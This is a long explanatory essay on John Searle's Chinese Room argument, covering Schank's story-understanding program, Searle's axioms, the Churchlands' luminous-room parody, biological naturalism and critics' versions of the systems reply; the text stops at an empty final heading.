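# Searle's Chinese Room and the claim that machines act only as tools of their designers

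## Background on minds, programs and meaning

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle argued that no computer understands anything merely because it runs the right program. His argument, known as the Chinese Room, began as a response to existing programs that answered questions about stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. When someone types in the story and asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the computer prints that he did not. The story doesn't include this detail, so a child who gave the same answer would have shown that she understood the story. If the computer didn't understand it, perhaps only the people who wrote the program and the person who read the printout did, which raises the question of whose answer it was.

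Searle, who died in 2025, held that the computer understands nothing, and that any meaning its symbols appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. People often infer from this that a computer also does nothing by itself, and that its designers and users act through it, as soldiers attack a city with a catapult. The step from the claim about meaning to the claim about action is bigger than it looks, partly because several of the words involved have special senses.

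### Aboutness, symbols and programs

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a wish for chocolate is about chocolate. Searle defines it as the feature by which certain mental states are "directed at or about objects and states of affairs in the world", and he notes that anxiety with no object lacks it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the psychologist Franz Brentano revived the medieval philosophical term in the nineteenth century and took intentionality to be the distinguishing feature of the mental. Sentences and photographs also seem to be about things, though perhaps only because the people who make and read them give them meaning.

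The term "intentionality" is unfortunate because it sounds like intending. An intention to buy an umbrella has intentionality because it is about an umbrella. The belief that it is raining also has intentionality, and a person can hold that belief without planning anything. Intentions are only one kind of intentional state, so a thing without intentionality has no intentions. But a machine might have states that are about the world, such as a record of last night's temperature, and still intend nothing.

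In this debate, syntax means the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by shape alone. Semantics means what the symbols mean or refer to. A clerk who knows no Finnish can file Finnish invoices using only syntax, by matching the first letter on each to the letter on a drawer. A Finnish accountant who notices that one of the invoices is for heating oil is using semantics. Logicians deliberately keep the two apart. They first define symbols and rules for manipulating strings of them, and then assign meanings. Searle thinks a computer has only the symbols and rules, without the meanings. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", it types "4", but in his view it has no idea that "4" means four, or that it means anything.

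A program is a set of rules exact enough to be followed without judgement. Long multiplication, as schools teach it, comes close, because a pupil can get the right product by writing down and carrying digits without knowing why the steps work. Philosophers call the relation between an abstract program and the physical system that runs it implementation, and a great many physical systems can run the same program. Searle cites a book by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that explains how to construct a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. A person can also run a program, and the Chinese Room depends on this, since Searle imagines himself running a program for Chinese, a language he cannot read.

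### Tests and theories of mind

One proposed way to find out whether a machine understands is the mathematician Alan Turing's (1950) test, which relies entirely on conversation. An interrogator exchanges written messages with competitors whom he cannot see, touch or hear. If a computer can pass for a person, people should grant that it is intelligent. Turing's sample answers imitate human weaknesses. When asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the respondent replies that it never could write poetry. It takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764, and its answer, 105621, is a hundred too low.

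The Turing test is based only on a machine's outputs. Philosophers disagree about whether outputs are enough to show understanding, and Searle designed the Chinese Room as a case that passes the test without any understanding.

Searle distinguishes two views of what a programmed computer is, which he calls strong AI and weak AI. Weak AI treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind, much as forecasters use computers to study storms, and he has no objection to it. Strong AI holds that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind because of its program, and that the program therefore explains human cognition. Searle replies that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. "Strong" refers to the claim that the computer has a mind, not to how capable it is. Strong AI could be false even if a system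 outperformed every human chess player and translator, while a limited program that gave its computer real understanding of ten sentences would do much to prove it true.

Strong AI draws on a more general theory, functionalism, which says that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role. In the same way, a brick or a heavy dictionary is a doorstop if it holds the door. For a functionalist, pain might be whatever state bodily damage typically causes and the sufferer wants to be rid of, whether it occurs in neurons or in something else. Computationalism, the computational form of the theory, adds that the relevant role is one in processing information. Computationalists think of remembering to buy milk in roughly the way we think of a shopping list, which does the same job on paper as on a phone because all that matters is what goes onto it and what the shopper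 later reads off.

If functionalism is correct, there seems to be no inherent reason why a computer could not have mental states. The Chinese Room argument, if sound, is therefore evidence against a leading theory of human minds, which is why it has drawn so much criticism from people with no stake in any particular machine. Functionalists need not favour the Turing test, though, because they care about internal causes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they can agree with Searle that the test relies too heavily on behaviour.

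### Schank's story program

The restaurant program came from Yale, where Roger Schank and his colleagues were trying to get computers to handle ordinary stories. Storytellers leave out most of what their listeners already know, and Schank proposed that much of this knowledge comes in ready-made sequences, which he called scripts. Schank's 1975 paper *Using Knowledge to Understand* describes a script as a predetermined causal chain that gives the normal course of events in a familiar situation. His restaurant script has parts for a customer, a waitress, a chef and a cashier, and it runs through four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. Each scene breaks down into elementary acts with code names, such as INGEST for eating and ATRANS for a change of possession, like handing over a tip. The script also includes a reason for the outing, "to get food so as to go down in hunger and up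 in pleasure".

Words such as "restaurant" or "diner" call up the script when the context is eating, but a delivery of fuel oil to a restaurant should not. The program then matches each new sentence to a place in the script's chain of events and fills the gaps with what must normally have happened, such as the customer sitting down. In one of Schank's examples, John orders a hamburger and finds it tasteless, which matches one point in the ordering scene and another in the eating scene. John then asks the waitress to yell at the chef. Nothing in the restaurant script matches that, so the program has to attach a smaller script for complaining at the right point.

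Searle pairs the story of the burned hamburger with one in which the customer is very pleased with his hamburger, leaves a large tip and pays his bill. Neither story mentions eating, but the expected answer for the second is that he ate the hamburger. A program with the restaurant script can fill in this step because eating comes between being served and paying. It can leave eating out of the first story because the customer departs from the script before that step.

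Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, wrote that their program, SAM, "is capable of using scripts to understand". Abelson was a psychologist, and they meant scripts as a theory of people as well as a technique for machines. In the summary by another psychologist, Gordon Bower (1979), each person learns hundreds of these routines, such as riding a bus or visiting a dentist, through experience or at second hand. Researchers had therefore proposed that a program might explain human understanding before Searle argued against the idea.

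Searle may still have been attacking a stronger claim than Schank himself made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1978 paper in which Schank explains that by "understand" he means that SAM can build a linked causal chain representing what took place in the story. SAM could do that, but this technical sense is much weaker than what people mean when they say a friend understood a story, and by 2015 Schank was denying that any computer can understand what a person tells it. Searle adds in a note that he does not take Schank to be committed to the strong claims. He also says that his argument does not depend on the details of Schank's work, and that it applies equally to ELIZA, Weizenbaum's conversation program of the 1960s, and to any other program that simulates human mental phenomena.

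The details matter to the question of who answered. Schank's group wrote its scripts by hand, and an early version of SAM had only three, for restaurants, buses and subways. In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson admit that nobody could begin to supply a script for every possible story. Because the machine held so little, all of it put there by known people, it is easy to attribute the "no" about the hamburger to the programmers. That is harder with today's language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce further text. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, SAM's sentence or two about restaurants could rarely surprise the people who built it, while a language model can generate many paragraphs that its makers did not expect. Searle ignores this difference in his argument about understanding, which he means to cover every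 program. The difference is harder to ignore for anyone who claims that designers act through their machines, because nobody wrote down the particular answer a language model gives.

### Earlier thought experiments

Before Searle, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) also looked for a mind by imagining someone inside a machine. He pictured a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, the visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that no mechanism could account for perception. Searle's conclusion is much narrower, because he thinks the brain is a machine that thinks.

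In a 1948 report, Turing described a chess-playing "paper machine", a set of instructions in ordinary language that a person carried out by hand. The operator did not have to know the rules of chess, or even that a game was going on, because a move such as "N–QB7" could be a meaningless string to him. An opponent outside the room might still reasonably think that someone inside played well.

The closest forerunner of the Chinese Room is a Soviet short story, Dneprov's *The Game* (1961), in which 1,400 young mathematicians pass binary numbers to one another across a stadium for about four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence into Russian from Portuguese, which none of them knows. Their professor declares that machines do not think. A delegate objects that single neurons do not think either, which is close to the reply critics made to Searle nineteen years later.

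### Three claims

Before the result of the game comes out, Dneprov's delegates have a quarrel of a different sort. One of them says that a machine solves problems only if you have it do so. The other asks whether people are not programmed too, and adds that a large machine could compose its own programs. This is no longer a dispute about whether anything in the stadium understood Portuguese. It concerns whose doing the translation was, and discussions of Searle often move from the one matter to the other without a pause. Three claims need separating:

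1. Programs do not suffice for meaning. Nothing comes to understand anything just by running a program.
2. Machine meaning is derived. Whatever a computer's symbols are about, they are about it because people gave them that meaning or read it into them.
3. Machines do not act on their own. What a machine does, its designers or users do through it.

Even if programs do not suffice for meaning, a robot's camera and arms might connect its symbols with real hamburgers, and the symbols might then have a meaning that nobody had given them. Searle has an answer to this, but it takes a further argument. And even if a machine's words do get all their meaning from people, its actions might still be its own. A parrot's words also get their meaning from people, but when a parrot that has learned to say "good morning" bites its owner, the bite is still the parrot's. Conversely, a lawyer who signs a contract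 for a client may understand every line, but the signature still binds the client.

Each of the claims needs its own argument, and the 1980 paper does not supply all of them. Searle argues at length that programs do not suffice for meaning, and he treats the claim that computer symbols have only borrowed meaning as part of the same result. He says much less about action. The closest he comes to an argument about it is the remark that "our tools are extensions of our purposes", which he offers to explain why people say that an automatic door knows when to open.

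## The Chinese Room argument step by step

Searle starts with a way to test any theory of mind, which is to ask what it would be like if your own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. Schank's program produced its answers by applying rules to symbols, so Searle imagines applying such rules himself, by hand, to symbols in a language he doesn't know.

### Inside the room

In the story, someone locks Searle in a room and gives him a large batch of Chinese writing. He is not even sure he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, for matching its symbols to the earlier ones and for handing back certain shapes in response. Searle understands the rules because English is his native language. To follow them, he only needs to recognise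 symbols by their shapes.

The people outside have names for these things that he never hears. They call the first batch a script (in Schank's sense), the second a story, and the third questions about the story. They call the English rules the program and the symbols he hands back the answers. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody reading his answers could tell them from a native speaker's. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990), published in *Scientific American*, gives a simpler version with baskets of symbols and a rule book. One question is about his favourite colour. He hands back symbols meaning that it is blue but that he also likes green a lot, without knowing that anyone has mentioned colours.

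In the 1980 version, the same people also give the man stories and questions in English, which he answers as well as any native speaker would. To a reader outside, his English and Chinese answers are equally good. But he answers the English questions because he knows what a hamburger is and what the story says about one, and he answers the Chinese questions by matching shapes. Turing's test would not detect this difference, which is obvious to the man.

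Searle uses the room against both claims of strong AI, but with unequal confidence. He flatly rejects the claim that a programmed computer understands, because in the room he has everything a program could give a computer and still understands nothing. He is more careful about the claim that programs explain human understanding. A supporter might say that when people understand English they are only shuffling more symbols by more rules. Searle finds this incredible but admits that he hasn't shown it to be false, only that nobody has given a reason to believe it. The computer scientist Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead But Not Yet Buried*, cites the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's similar view that the argument shows cognition can't be computation alone, though computation may be part of it.

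Some critics objected that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed. He understands stories in English, fewer in French, fewer still in German, and none in Chinese, but his argument needs only the clear cases, English and Chinese. Damper doubts that the room is a clear case. He learned his multiplication tables by rote, and the more he used them on problems, the more he felt he understood multiplication. He also complains that nobody knows what it would be like to carry out a program of the necessary size, so readers fill in the details differently and reach different verdicts. The multiplication example is not very close to the room because, as Damper admits, a schoolchild has a teacher and a problem to work on. The man in the room has neither, and his rules refer only to shapes, so it is hard to see how he could learn that a particular squiggle means "hamburger". But Damper is right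 that readers are judging a case far outside anyone's experience.

### Two versions of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses the story into a short reductio, an argument that refutes a view by drawing a false consequence from it. Let C be a program for conversing fluently in Chinese.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program C such that any computing system that runs C thereby comes to understand Chinese.
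2. I could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 spells out what strong AI means. If the program is what makes a computer understand, it must produce understanding in every system that runs it, including a person with a rule book, so a single exception refutes the view. Searle insists on the word "must" because he defines strong AI as the view that thinking is nothing more than running the right program. On that definition, computers with the right programs have to be thinking, not just possibly thinking.

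Some defenders of AI accept this result but make a weaker claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt concede that passing the Turing test does not logically guarantee understanding. They argue that people can still build computers that meet the ordinary criteria for understanding, and that some programs already do. The Chinese Room does not refute that claim, because refuting it would require evidence about particular machines.

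Premise 2 rests on the story and makes two assumptions. The first is that a man following instructions really does run the program. Turing's paper machine makes this plausible, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor came to deny it, arguing that a symbol must cause the next step directly, without a man in between. Searle thought this was perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. The second assumption is that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does. Most critics attack this assumption, saying that the man is only one part of what runs the program. Searle responds by having the man memorise the rule book.

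Searle set out a more general argument in a 1984 book. In the 1990 article he numbers its steps:

- Axiom 1. A computer program is purely formal, which is to say that it consists of syntax.
- Axiom 2. The human mind has contents, or semantics.
- Axiom 3. Syntax alone neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
- Conclusion 1. A program alone neither constitutes a mind nor suffices for one.

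X constitutes Y if Y consists in X, as being a triangle consists in having three straight sides. X is sufficient for Y if X guarantees Y. So axiom 3 denies both that meaning consists in some kind of symbol-handling and that symbol-handling guarantees meaning.

Axiom 1 comes from the way computer scientists define programs. A rule in one of Turing's early machines might be to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. The rule is the same whether the 0s and 1s are ink marks or voltages, and whatever the programmer wants them to stand for. For axiom 2, Searle reminds readers that when he thinks about the last presidential election, the words that go through his mind are about the election because of the meanings he attaches to them.

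Axiom 3 is the controversial one, and Searle supports it in different ways. He says that the Chinese Room demonstrated it, but also that it is true by definition at one level, and in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he calls it a "simple logical truth". A thought experiment might persuade someone who began with an open mind, but it is unnecessary if the axiom is a truth of logic.

Searle offers one argument for axiom 3 that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what understanding feels like. Suppose the man in the room decides to treat the symbols as moves in a game of chess, while a woman looking in through the window decides they are predictions about the stock market. Searle concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own, because there is no limit to the ways people could interpret them. This is persuasive for a few symbols on a slip of paper. But he doesn't give a second interpretation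 of a long conversation, and it is far from obvious that an afternoon of questions and answers about restaurants could be read as a legal game of chess.

Another difficulty is the step from the axioms to running machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, and therefore following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. A recipe alone doesn't produce a cake, but a cook who follows it does. Similarly, a program can't add until a computer runs it, and the running computer is a physical process with physical effects. However, recipes require particular ingredients, such as flour and butter, while a program can run on any material that can implement its steps. Searle relies on this difference. If the same program could run on water pipes, then whatever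 silicon chips contribute beyond the program's own steps can't be what strong AI means by understanding.

### What Searle does not claim

The 1980 paper ends with a series of questions and answers in which Searle concedes that machines can think. He considers this obvious, because human beings are machines and they think. He says a machine built by people could also think if its nervous system were sufficiently like ours, since the same causes would have the same effects. He adds that quite different materials might work too, as Martians might have minds and brains made of other stuff. He regards this as an empirical question, like whether something with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Ten years later he allowed that silicon chips or vacuum tubes might turn out to work.

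Searle accepts that a digital computer could think, in the rather trivial sense that brains think and can be described as running any number of programs. He denies only that something could think solely because it is a computer with the right program.

The conclusion that a program is not sufficient for understanding is narrower than what people often take from the Chinese Room, and arguably narrower than what Searle himself says, since he states outright that Schank's computer understands nothing. It leaves open that a machine running a program understands because of something else about the machine. To rule that out, Searle has to add that the computer has nothing relevant apart from its program. He comes close to acknowledging this in 1990, when he says that his computers give off heat and make humming noises, and that he sees no logically compelling reason why they could not give off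 consciousness too. He thinks the idea is scientifically out of the question, but adds that the Chinese Room is not supposed to refute it. A supporter of strong AI would not want to defend the idea anyway, since the consciousness would come from the hardware.

For the same reason, Searle doesn't much mind what he calls the many mansions reply, which is that engineers will one day find out which causal processes matter and build devices that have them. His only objection is that "artificial intelligence" would then mean whatever artificially produces a mind, and no longer the definite thesis that mental processes are computations.

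### Simulation and duplication

Searle argues that many people have thought computation was enough for a mind because they confuse simulating something with duplicating it. In his examples, a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, a simulated five-alarm fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, a perfect simulation of burning petrol won't run a car, and a simulation of digestion won't digest a pizza. A simulation, he says, needs only the right input, the right output, and a program that turns one into the other, whether the subject is love, pain or arithmetic. He rejects the view that computers can understand numbers but will never fall in love, since he thinks computation alone produces neither.

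Arithmetic is an awkward example for Searle. If a computer simulates a clerk adding up a restaurant bill, the simulation produces the actual total, and the customer can pay it. A simulated calculation therefore seems to be a real calculation, even though a simulated storm is not a real storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions artificial hearts, which raise a similar doubt because it is unclear whether they simulate hearts or are hearts made of other materials. Damper takes another example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, in which a car's computer simulates the mechanical system that used to manage the engine. The computer senses the engine's condition and adjusts the fuel mixture, and the engine runs. The simulation can do the old system's job only because sensors and controls connect the computer to the engine.

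Chalmers proposes as a general rule that a simulation of a thing is a real instance of it when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. Calculation may meet this condition, but wetness does not, since it requires water. The rule alone does not settle whether understanding meets it. Functionalists think it does, like calculation, while Searle thinks it does not, like digestion.

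Searle could deny even that computers calculate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he holds that a computer's apparent calculation is only "as-if" calculation. He grants that his desk adding machine has calculating capacities but says that it has no intentionality, so nothing in the machine is about numbers. "Calculate" seems to have two senses here. In the first, a machine calculates if it reliably turns "2 plus 2" into "4". In the second, it would have to be thinking about two and four, and whether a program can bring that about is the original question.

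Searle's rainstorm example shows only that simulating something doesn't always produce it, which functionalists can accept. Whether simulating understanding produces understanding needs a separate argument, and Searle's is the Chinese Room. Copeland thinks Searle misuses simulation there as well. Searle is right that a man who simulates a neural network that understands Chinese doesn't necessarily understand Chinese himself. But by the same logic, the man's failure to understand doesn't show that the network fails too.

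### The luminous room

In the same issue of *Scientific American*, Paul and Patricia Churchland argued in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990) that Searle had assumed what he needed to prove. The Churchlands, philosophers who draw heavily on neuroscience, are unusual among his critics in agreeing that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They also expect the older style of AI, which manipulates symbols by rules, to fail because the brain doesn't work like that. But they deny that anyone can know this in advance by reflecting on syntax. The research programme rested on the hope that symbol-handling of the right structure would produce mental states, and axiom 3 is the denial of that hope. In their estimate, axiom 3 carries "90 percent of the weight" of the conclusion.

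To show what is wrong, they construct a parallel argument about light:

- Axiom 1. Electricity is a force, and so is magnetism.
- Axiom 2. What is essential to light is its luminance.
- Axiom 3. Forces alone neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it.
- Conclusion 1. Electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it.

They imagine a critic responding soon after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light and electromagnetic waves were the same thing. The critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this creates electromagnetic waves, so there ought to be light, yet the room stays dark. The third axiom is false, though it looks obvious to anyone who has waved a magnet about and seen no light. The man is moving the magnet too slowly by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, and the waves he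 makes are much too long and too weak for human eyes to see. If Maxwell had said so, the critic could have replied that speed was irrelevant and that the room already contained everything his theory required.

The Churchlands add the real cases of Bishop Berkeley, who found it unintelligible that sound could be waves of compressed air, and of Blake and Goethe, who could not conceive of light as small particles. The Churchlands argue that a failure of imagination, even among clever people, is poor evidence about the nature of things nobody understands yet, and they believe meaning is still one of those things.

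Searle replies that the two cases aren't alike. Electromagnetic waves have physical powers, and physicists could discover that those powers account for everything light does. The 0s and 1s of a program have no physical powers to discover. As symbols, they can only bring about the next step when the machine is running. If the Churchlands mean the physics of the machine, there is an analogy with light, but it doesn't help strong AI, because on that view the physics doesn't matter. Searle also rejects the complaint that he assumed axiom 3 without arguing for it. He says that he took it to be a logical truth, and he supports it with the story of the chess moves.

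Searle is surely right that the number 0 has no hidden physical force. But he considers only abstract symbols and the physics of a particular material, and a programmed computer also has a causal organization. When engineers program a computer, they arrange which of its physical states will cause which others, and they could set up the same arrangement in many different materials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that rearranging causes in this way is precisely what could give something a mind. The luminous room doesn't show that Dennett is right, and Churchland and Churchland themselves say that axiom 3 may be true. It does show that an argument of this form can have a false conclusion even when its third premise seems obvious to everyone.

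### Causal powers and biological naturalism

Searle's own account of the mind begins with a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. He infers that anything else that could cause a mind would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's, that no artefact could get them just by running a program, and that the brain itself doesn't produce minds solely by running one. His example is thirst, some kinds of which come from neurons firing in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, under the influence of the substance angiotensin II. A simulation could represent all these events correctly without making anything thirsty.

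The requirement of equal causal powers is less strict than it sounds. Searle compares it to saying that an electric motor must match a petrol engine's power output to drive a car as fast. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he points out that aeroplanes don't need feathers to fly, but they do need the power to overcome gravity, as birds do. We know what power flight requires but not what power minds require, so the requirement amounts to little more than that whatever causes minds must be able to cause them.

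Churchland and Churchland therefore ask which of the brain's powers an artificial mind would need. Brains can smell bad when they rot, but an artificial mind presumably need not, just as a flying machine need not lay eggs. The Churchlands cite the engineer Carver Mead, whose group at the California Institute of Technology built an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea, the hearing organ of the inner ear, on electronic chips. The chips respond to real light and sound in real time, and their output is very similar to that of the organs they copy, although they contain no neurochemicals. This is good evidence that some of the brain's early processing doesn't depend on its chemistry, but much weaker evidence about understanding. The Churchlands themselves say that the artificial retina can't see anything, since it isn't connected to the rest of a brain.

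Searle calls his position biological naturalism. It holds that brain processes cause conscious states, which are themselves higher-level features of the brain. He considers the mind a biological phenomenon, like digestion or milk production, and accuses his opponents of a kind of dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are separate things. Although they don't believe in souls, they believe a mind could exist in any material that runs the right program, which Searle thinks makes the mind too independent of the body. Dennett and others also accused Searle of dualism, because he insists on describing the mind from the first-person point of view.

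In 1980 Searle wrote mainly about understanding and intentionality. By 2010 he was saying that the room had shown that programs are not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he came to identify intrinsic intentionality with conscious intentionality. Intrinsic intentionality is the aboutness that a thing has without anyone else conferring it. In his view, a belief about rain can be unconscious for a while, but it must be able to become conscious.

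The link with consciousness would help the original argument by explaining why the man's own point of view should decide whether he understands. Without it, a critic can say that the man might understand Chinese unconsciously. But the link is an extra premise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support it. Someone who rejects it could hold that a program creates understanding without any consciousness. Dennett suspects a confusion here between having meaningful states and being aware that they are meaningful.

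The Chinese Room also makes the problem of other minds harder to avoid. Critics at Yale had told Searle that we know other people understand only from their behaviour, so we should also credit a computer with understanding if it behaves as well as they do. Searle answered that his question was what we attribute to other people when we say they have minds, not how we know they have them. He said it can't be just computation and its output, because the room has both without understanding, but this answer works only for someone who already accepts that the room doesn't understand.

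Searle says we attribute mental states to dogs and monkeys because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and because we can see that they have eyes, noses and skin much like ours. He would attribute mental states to a convincing robot too, until he learned that it ran on a formal program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes visitors from another planet who speak our language but don't share our biology. We would probably believe that they understood us long before anyone had looked inside their heads.

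The encyclopedia also raises a difficulty about evolution. Natural selection acts on behaviour. If a creature could behave exactly as we do without understanding anything, as Searle says, then understanding gave our ancestors no advantage, and it is puzzling that they acquired it. Searle might reply that animals evolve with the materials they have, and that in creatures built of nerve cells, understanding may have been the available way to produce useful behaviour, even if a system of water pipes could have produced it without understanding.

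## The reply that the whole system understands

People who make the systems reply agree with Searle that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. But they say he is part of a larger system that does understand the story. The system also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and pencils for his calculations, and the stock of Chinese symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey says the man is only the system's central processing unit, the component of a computer that carries out instructions.

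Schank was inconsistent about what did the understanding. He credits the computer in the title of his 1978 paper and the program, SAM, in the text. A computer has a memory as well as a processor, so the man stands in for at most part of Schank's machine.

### Searle's answers

Searle, who also calls the reply "the systems theory", first answers it by putting the whole system inside the man. Suppose the man memorises the ledger and all the symbols, and does the calculations in his head. He can then leave the room and work outdoors, but he still has no idea which symbol means "hamburger". Searle says that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because the system is just a part of him.

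The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's case of Otto, who has lost his memory and uses notebooks to make up for it. If Otto can move information out of his head without losing an ability, Searle ought to be able to move information into his head without losing one. So if the room understood Chinese, the man should understand it once he has memorised everything. The comparison helps Searle less than it seems to, because the man does keep the room's ability to answer questions. He still doesn't know what he is saying, but Searle's critics doubt that the man's knowledge is the right test of whether the system understands.

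Searle says he is embarrassed to give even this much of an answer, because he finds the reply so implausible. According to the reply, a person who doesn't understand Chinese can, together with some bits of paper, form a system that does. He thinks this idea could appeal only to someone in the grip of an ideology.

Some defenders respond that the man who has memorised the rules contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the two have little to do with each other. Searle replies that they aren't even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only that one squiggle comes after another. He adds that the Chinese subsystem is part of the English one, since the man runs it by following rules in English. That makes the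 Chinese subsystem depend on the man's English, but it doesn't settle what the Chinese subsystem knows. When Searle describes its knowledge, he is describing what the man knows about it.

Searle then asks why anyone should believe in a subsystem that understands Chinese. The only reason he can find is that the man has a program that lets him give the same answers as a Chinese speaker, so he passes the Turing test. But whether passing is enough to show understanding is one of the points in dispute, so Searle accuses the systems reply of begging the question, or assuming what it needs to prove. The accusation seems fair against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who says that a system that displays the apparent capacity to understand Chinese would have to understand it. It has less force against someone who says only that Searle hasn't shown that the system lacks understanding.

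Searle's last objection is that the systems reply implies that too many things have minds. At some level of description his stomach processes information, and it runs any number of programs. If an input, an output and a program in between are enough for understanding, then his stomach understands something, and so do his heart and liver. Searle rejects the answer that the room takes in information while the stomach takes in food. The Chinese symbols carry no more information to the man in the room than food does, and outsiders could treat whatever passes through his digestive organs as information. Searle makes the same objection to a remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy that even thermostats have beliefs. He argues that a science of the mind should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, which is impossible if those have minds too.

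This is a good objection to the view that every program with inputs and outputs produces a mind. But strong AI is the narrower view that the *right* program does, and nobody has found a stomach that runs a program for conversing in Chinese. Searle might reply that someone could interpret a stomach as running one, but that interpretation would be hard to maintain. If a visitor asks the room a new question about the waitress's tip, the room gives a relevant answer. If someone devised a code that translated one day's digestion into remarks about restaurants, they would probably have to rewrite it after the next meal to keep the remarks relevant.

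### From the man to the system

Even if nobody has shown that the system understands Chinese, Searle still needs a reason to infer that it doesn't from the fact that the man doesn't. Copeland argues in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* that the original story doesn't give one. Its premise is that no amount of symbol-handling will enable the man to understand Chinese, and its conclusion is that no amount of symbol-handling by the man will enable the system to understand Chinese. Copeland compares this to arguing that because Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company he works for has never done so.

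Copeland has also used a version in which a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan, though the clerk's company might. Damper objects that a company can have assets only because the law has created it to act in place of individuals, which isn't true of the room. The difference is real, but the example only needs to show that an argument of this form can have a true premise and a false conclusion. Brains are another example because, as the Churchlands point out, no neuron in a brain understands English, although the whole brain does.

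When Searle moves the man outdoors, he repairs the argument by adding two premises. He assumes that the system is part of the man, and that if a man can't do something, no part of him can do it. The argument is now valid, so Copeland attacks the second premise, which he calls the Part-Of principle. He says Searle gives no support for it.

He imagines that AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his brain, without damaging it or impairing his faculties. They connect that area to a keyboard and a screen. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. When the researchers type in formulas, correct proofs appear on the screen, but the man doesn't understand them. So a part of him can prove the theorems even though he can't. Searle could insist that the man can prove them because a part of him can. But Searle would then be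 overruling what the man says about himself, and the Chinese Room argument depends on believing the man in the room when he says he doesn't understand Chinese.

Damper finds such scenarios wildly implausible, and Harnad dismisses them as "heroics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a more ordinary example from Copeland, that parts of our brains solve tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls, though most of us couldn't solve one ourselves. Searle could say that this is only as-if solving. He could also accept the kidnapping case but keep the principle for understanding, arguing that a program might produce proofs without understanding them.

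Copeland thinks the principle fails even if it is restricted. If the researchers could make the victim's liver do everything a brain does, with its own connections to the outside world, the liver might understand things that he didn't. Searle has particular reason to agree, because he thinks that anything with the brain's causal powers could have a mind. A second working brain grown in a man's abdomen might understand Chinese even though the man did not. So the Part-Of principle seems to be false for understanding too, even on Searle's own theory. He could still deny that a memorised program resembles a second brain, but he would need other grounds, since the man is equally ignorant of Chinese in both cases.

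The philosopher John Haugeland thinks Searle has confused two levels. Searle asks what it would be like to consciously carry out, in his own mind, the operations that are enough, according to a theory, to produce another mind. Haugeland says Searle would be only the implementer, so we could learn nothing about the mind he was implementing from his failure to understand Chinese.

Margaret Boden, who also writes on the philosophy of AI, argues similarly that people, not their brains, see bean sprouts and understand English. In her view, the brain makes it possible for a person to understand, but saying that the brain itself understands is a category mistake, which means describing one kind of thing in terms that suit only another. She accuses Searle of making this mistake in a version of the story where he sits inside a robot and does the work of its brain. Searle rejects the distinction. In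 a passage that Copeland cites, he says there is nothing odd about saying that his brain understands English, and that denying it would be like insisting that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. This part of the dispute may be mostly about words. Boden makes a stronger point when she observes that the man is a conscious agent and a processor is not. The story leads us to look at the system from the position of one of its components, where it is hard to see the whole.

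The philosopher David Cole reversed the story to show how misleading that position can be. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and fully aware of what it was doing, such as squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would find it hard to believe that this squirting produced someone who understood English. Even if they thought only in Chinese, it wouldn't follow that Cole understood Chinese or didn't understand English.

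### Two minds in one head

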